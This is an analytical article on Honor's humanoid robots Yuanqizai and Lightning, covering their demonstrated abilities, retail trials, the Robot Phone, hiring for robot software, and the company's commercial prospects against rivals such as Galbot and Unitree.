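Honor wants Yuanqizai, the smaller of its two humanoids, to work around people. Days before the robot's debut at MWC in Barcelona, TechNode's *Honor reportedly to launch first humanoid robot at MWC 2026* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that it would deliver products in shops and keep people company at home. At the launch, Honor named shopping assistance, workplace inspections and "especially supportive companionship" as uses for its robots. The robots are 1.2 to 1.5 metres tall, according to CnTechPost's *Honor unveils 1st humanoid robot ahead of MWC in pivot to AI* (2026), and Honor is avoiding competition with companies such as Tesla over industrial strength.

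eWeek's *China's Honor Unveils Moonwalking Humanoid Robot, Sparks Awe at MWC 2026* describes the robot dancing on stage with human performers to an Imagine Dragons song, moonwalking and attempting a backflip. A dance is a fixed sequence that a robot can learn by copying a reference motion, much as some robots learn to run, but a shop assistant has to work out what a customer wants and then fetch it.

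Honor's web page for the robot lists voice interaction, navigation and dancing, but no task that needs hands. The robot directory Humanoid.Guide gives Honor's humanoid three points for navigation and none for manipulation, though the zero may only mean that the directory had no information.

The best-documented example of Yuanqizai working in a shop is a four-day event in Hong Kong, which *HONOR 人形機械人 元氣仔 殺入香港 四日限定做店長兼跳機械舞* (Cho, 2026) announced on its opening day. Honor gave the robot the title of temporary store manager at its shop in a Yuen Long mall while promoting its Magic V6 folding phone. The programme had the robot greet visitors, make heart gestures, pose for photos and dance at noon, 3 p.m. and 6 p.m., but did not have it sell or fetch anything.

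A rival's robot was already doing more of a shop assistant's job. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Robot-run store debuts in Shanghai* (2026) describes a 9-square-metre kiosk where a robot from the start-up Galbot is the only employee. When a customer asks for a cola, the robot takes the bottle from the shelf and puts it on the counter. Honor has not shown Yuanqizai handling goods, though a small kiosk with known shelves is much easier to work in than an ordinary shop.

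If Honor wanted to build shop robots in quantity, it could start by putting them in its own stores. By one count, it has about 5,000 stores in China. Honor's own figure of 52,000 retail stores presumably includes stores in other countries and stores run by partners. One robot for each of the 5,000 would equal 18% of the 28,000 humanoids that Morgan Stanley had projected would be sold in China in 2026, according to CnTechPost.

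Humanoid.Guide lists Honor's robot at $55,999 but marks the price as unverified. At that price, 5,000 robots would cost $280 million, or about 3% of Honor's five-year AI budget. Honor could afford to equip its shops with robots, but there is no public evidence that it has started.

### A robot dog, a hand and a six-layer plan

Honor is also reportedly working on a robot dog and a robotic hand. Both reports are plausible, because Honor is advertising for engineers to design dexterous hands and to train four-legged and wheeled robots. The adverts don't show that a working machine exists.

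The new machines would suit the uses Honor names in the same notice, which are retail stores, "intelligent inspection" and home companionship. The list is nearly the same as in March. A robot that inspects a workplace mainly has to carry cameras and other sensors around a building, and four legs are steadier than two on stairs and rough floors. Wheels are simpler than legs in a shop with a flat floor, but any robot that fetches goods needs a good hand.

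Honor is also hiring for vision-language-action (VLA) models and world models. A VLA model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the box on the shelf", into movements. A world model predicts what will happen if the robot takes a certain action. Lightning did not need either kind of model to follow a known course.

Honor's longest-term plan is to build a six-layer embodied AI ecosystem in three to five years, according to Caixin's digest. Counting from the April race, that means between 2029 and 2031. The digest does not name the layers or the person who announced them.

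### Phones first, robots second

Li Jian has made robots part of a broader plan for AI devices. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 18 July, he said AI would develop from a tool into a "partner-like humanlike life form", according to ifeng's *荣耀CEO李健：AI将向“伙伴型类人生命体”演进* (2026). He described a personal AI agent that people carry with them and that coordinates their other devices with larger models in the cloud. Honor's new operating system, Agentic OS, is meant to run this agent.

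When asked about fears that AI might become self-aware, Li said self-awareness would be a natural result of advanced value alignment (matching an AI's values to people's) rather than a loss of control. The report of his speech includes no evidence for this claim, and a robot's ability to run well doesn't support it.

Li gave a more practical account on 12 August, when Honor launched the Robot Phone, a smartphone with a camera on a small motorised arm. The arm rises out of the phone's body, steadies the picture and follows the subject. The camera can also nod or sway to music during a conversation with the phone's AI.

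TechNode's *Honor Launches Robot Phone with Gimbal Camera and AI Agent Features* (2026) reports that the arm has four degrees of freedom, or independent movements. National Business Daily's *荣耀推出万元“机器人手机”，CEO：会让大家看到很多不同* (2026) lists three axes, so the fourth movement probably raises the camera. Dezeen's *Honor's Robot Phone is a smartphone with an articulating arm*, which covered an earlier preview, gave the camera's resolution as 200 megapixels.

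Li told reporters that phones would remain Honor's "first growth curve", the business that supports the company. According to National Business Daily, the second would be the Robot Phone, embodied AI (which includes the humanoids), Agentic OS and connected household devices. Li said much of the new robot-led business was still to come, and he gave no revenue target for it.

On the same evening, Li predicted a boom in AI devices within two or three years (Zhang, 2026, *荣耀CEO李健：未来2-3年将迎来AI终端大爆发*). That would mean by August 2029, but he was talking about AI devices in general and did not promise a household humanoid by then.

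On 1 September, TechWeb reported that Honor's robot business would focus on the consumer market. The report named no speaker and gave no details. This fits Honor's emphasis on companionship in March, but not workplace inspection, which is a service for businesses. Honor may have narrowed its plans over the summer, or it may only mean that consumers come first.

### What customers can buy

Honor has no documented sales of a humanoid robot and has not named a customer or commercial partner for one. Humanoid.Guide lists Honor's robot as unavailable for purchase. Zhang describes a partnership Honor announced with Alibaba, but it is for an AI model that runs on phones.

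The unverified price of $55,999 would be about 40 times the Robot Phone's starting price. Few households would pay that much for a machine whose best-documented skills are walking, talking and dancing, though Honor may be able to cut the price substantially.

Yuanqizai has had some testing outside a shop. It completed the half marathon course in April, according to IT168, and Honor's web page says it won the event's award for best gait. This is useful evidence that it may be suited to inspection work, which involves a lot of walking, though engineers changed its battery during the course.

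The robot games in August were a more relevant test. Of the 50 events, 21 simulated work such as household services, manufacturing and emergency rescue. IT168 reported beforehand that Yuanqizai would enter events for its size class, including some of these practical tasks. Honor's announcement during the games covered only Lightning's speeds, not how well the smaller Yuanqizai performed.

### Lightning's work since the race

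Honor has mostly used Lightning as an advertisement since April. In June, it showed both humanoids at a technology festival in Shenzhen, where visitors could also try its other products in its flagship store, according to the Securities Times. In early July, the robot faced 20 artists at Honor's headquarters for Xinhua's *Int'l artists take on Honor's record-breaking robot "Lightning"* (2026), a short promotional video.

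A three-day robot tour of Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, included a shopping centre's anniversary and a music festival. According to an article on China.com, the tour drew more than 90,000 onlookers. The article reads like a press release and carries a disclaimer from the site, so the figure is weak evidence of the tour's popularity.

The foreign appearances followed the same pattern. TechWeb reports on Lightning and Yuanqizai in Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, then immediately turns to phone sales, saying that Honor sold more than half of Malaysia's folding phones in the second quarter and was one of the top two smartphone brands in the Middle East. In Milan on 22 November, Lightning appeared with the Italian sprinter Filippo Tortu, and Yuanqizai attended the awards ceremony. 凤凰网科技 calls the visit part of Honor's global branding and does not report that either robot ran the course.

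On its web page, Honor describes Lightning as "made for active companionship" and "coming soon to urban night runs and street sports". A robot accompanying an ordinary runner could go at 3 m/s, less than half of Lightning's race pace. With the braking and reaction time assumed earlier, it would need about 2 metres to stop instead of almost 10. That makes the idea less dangerous than it sounds, but city streets have children, dogs and cyclists, all of which the race kept out of the robots' lane.

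### What Lightning shares with Honor's phones

In August, Li gave the fullest list so far of what the robots and phones share: dense batteries, cooling, high-precision structures, communications and AI simulation. National Business Daily quotes him as saying they have "some underlying technologies" in common, a more cautious claim than the advertisements make.

Simulation is one of the more believable items, because engineers can use the same software and materials data to predict how a phone hinge or a robot's knee will wear. Li Zheng's account of the broken knee also gives a specific example of metalworking knowledge passing from phones to the robot. Batteries and cooling are harder to assess. Honor could use the same type of cell in both products but has not said that it does, and a phone has no room for Lightning's pump, hoses and radiator.

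Honor's advertisements describe the transfer in reverse, from robot to phone. In a promise that appeared on TechWeb on 22 August, Honor said technology proven on the track would go back into the Magic9. The phone was due on 28 September, just over a month after Lightning began racing at the games.

That left little time for the robot to influence the phone. Fang Fei, head of Honor's product lines, told reporters that the Robot Phone's appearance and internal layout went through more than ten versions in over half a year. If the Magic9 took as long, Honor had settled much of its design before the sprints, and perhaps before the half marathon.

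The Robot Phone also showed that late changes are possible. A month or two before its launch, Fang's team found that the camera arm would survive only about a year of flipping up and down. The team came up with 18 alternative materials in a week and urgently tested them with its suppliers. Honor could have made a similar change to the Magic9 based on something it learned from Lightning, but it could hardly have added a new cooling system that late.

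The WIN2 claim is just as vague. According to the technology site ifanr, it covers energy supply, heat management, precision manufacturing and reliability engineering. Almost any phone draws on all of these fields. Honor could make the claim testable by naming one component, material or manufacturing process and saying which product had it first.

In September, Honor also said that robot technology could help its devices understand context and a user's behaviour, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. That understanding would have to come from a robot that interacts with people, such as Yuanqizai. Lightning had to follow a road and keep its balance, so Honor could learn little from its races about what phone users want.

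### Liquid cooling in industry

Du Xiaodi's suggestion that Lightning's cooling and structural reliability could be useful in industry is more convincing than the phone advertisements. Many industrial jobs need high torque for long periods. A robot holding a 10 kg part half a metre from its shoulder needs about 49 N·m of torque at that joint, plus enough to hold up the arm itself. The motor gives off heat the whole time, even though the arm is still.

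Suppose that is the most the shoulder motor can hold indefinitely. If liquid cooling doubled the motor's continuous torque, as in the earlier example, the arm could hold a part weighing more than 20 kg, because the arm's own weight would stay about the same. Honor would still have to show that the hoses and seals last for years in a factory.

A companion robot has much less use for this technology. If Yuanqizai weighed 35 kg, like Unitree's G1, and walked at 1 m/s with the cost of transport assumed for Lightning, it would use about 170 watts to move, a tenth of the estimate for Lightning's race. Even if it walked half as efficiently, fans or bare metal housings could probably remove the heat. A liquid loop would add cost and weight, and it could leak in the owner's home.

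Honor's most distinctive hardware is better suited to factories than homes, but the company says it will focus on consumers. It could sell cooled joints to other robot makers or build an industrial robot later, but it has announced neither.

### Honor's commercial chances

Honor has advantages that most robot start-ups lack. It can try robots among real customers in its shops, where staff can help when something goes wrong. A robot that misunderstands a question about a phone does little harm, and each failure gives the engineers data. The same shops could later sell and repair robots. Honor can also use its purchasing power to get parts early and cheaply.

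Honor does not need robots to make a profit right away, either. Li said its phone sales grew by 9% and its revenue by 11% in the first half of 2026. He also admitted that Honor would have priced the Robot Phone quite differently if it had gone by cost and investment. The phone starts at 9,999 yuan, while the market had expected about 15,000. If Honor is willing to price humanoids the same way, it could build a market before a smaller company could afford to.

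But this support depends on the phone business. National Business Daily cites an estimate from the research firm TrendForce that memory prices have risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025. Li compared Honor to an eagle meeting a storm just as it prepares to take off. Under that pressure, Honor may cut a robot programme that brings in no money.

Shops are not an advantage unique to Honor, either. Honor has far more of them than Unitree, but Unitree already sells robots in its own store. Unitree opened the store, its first directly run one in China, in central Beijing in May 2026, and customers there can watch the G1 humanoid and place orders, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* (2026).

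Kang Yu of Shoucheng Holdings argues that the harder problems are motion control and large-model software. Lightning partly addresses motion control, since few robots run as well. But running repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times. Handling objects, which Lightning's races did not test, requires a robot to adjust its grip to a different shape, weight and surface each time.

Safety near people is another problem that running does not solve. Cutting power to the motors usually makes a wheeled robot with a low centre of gravity safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. If a 35 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres in a fall, it releases about 200 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from 4 metres. A companion robot for an elderly person or a child would need to fall very rarely and avoid landing on anyone when it did.

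A household robot also has to last. Walking two hours a day at two steps a second is more than 5 million steps a year, over 400 times Lightning's estimated number of landings in the half marathon. The steps are much gentler, but a household has no crew with spare parts. Honor nearly launched a phone with a camera arm that would have worn out in a year, and a humanoid has many more joints, which also have to carry its weight.

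Kang thinks big technology companies will inevitably enter the business because the barrier to making hardware is low. If she is right, Honor will face rivals with similar money and suppliers, and software will matter more. Honor's search for VLA engineers suggests that it sees the need for better software, but it has not shown a robot using a VLA model to do useful work in a shop or a home.

She also warned the industry against chasing unprofitable orders and urged it to look for commercial viability. The warning applies to Honor because the company can create demand by buying its own robots. Putting a Yuanqizai in all 5,000 of its Chinese stores would be poor evidence that anyone else wanted one. Repeat orders from an outside retailer, at a published price, would be much better evidence.
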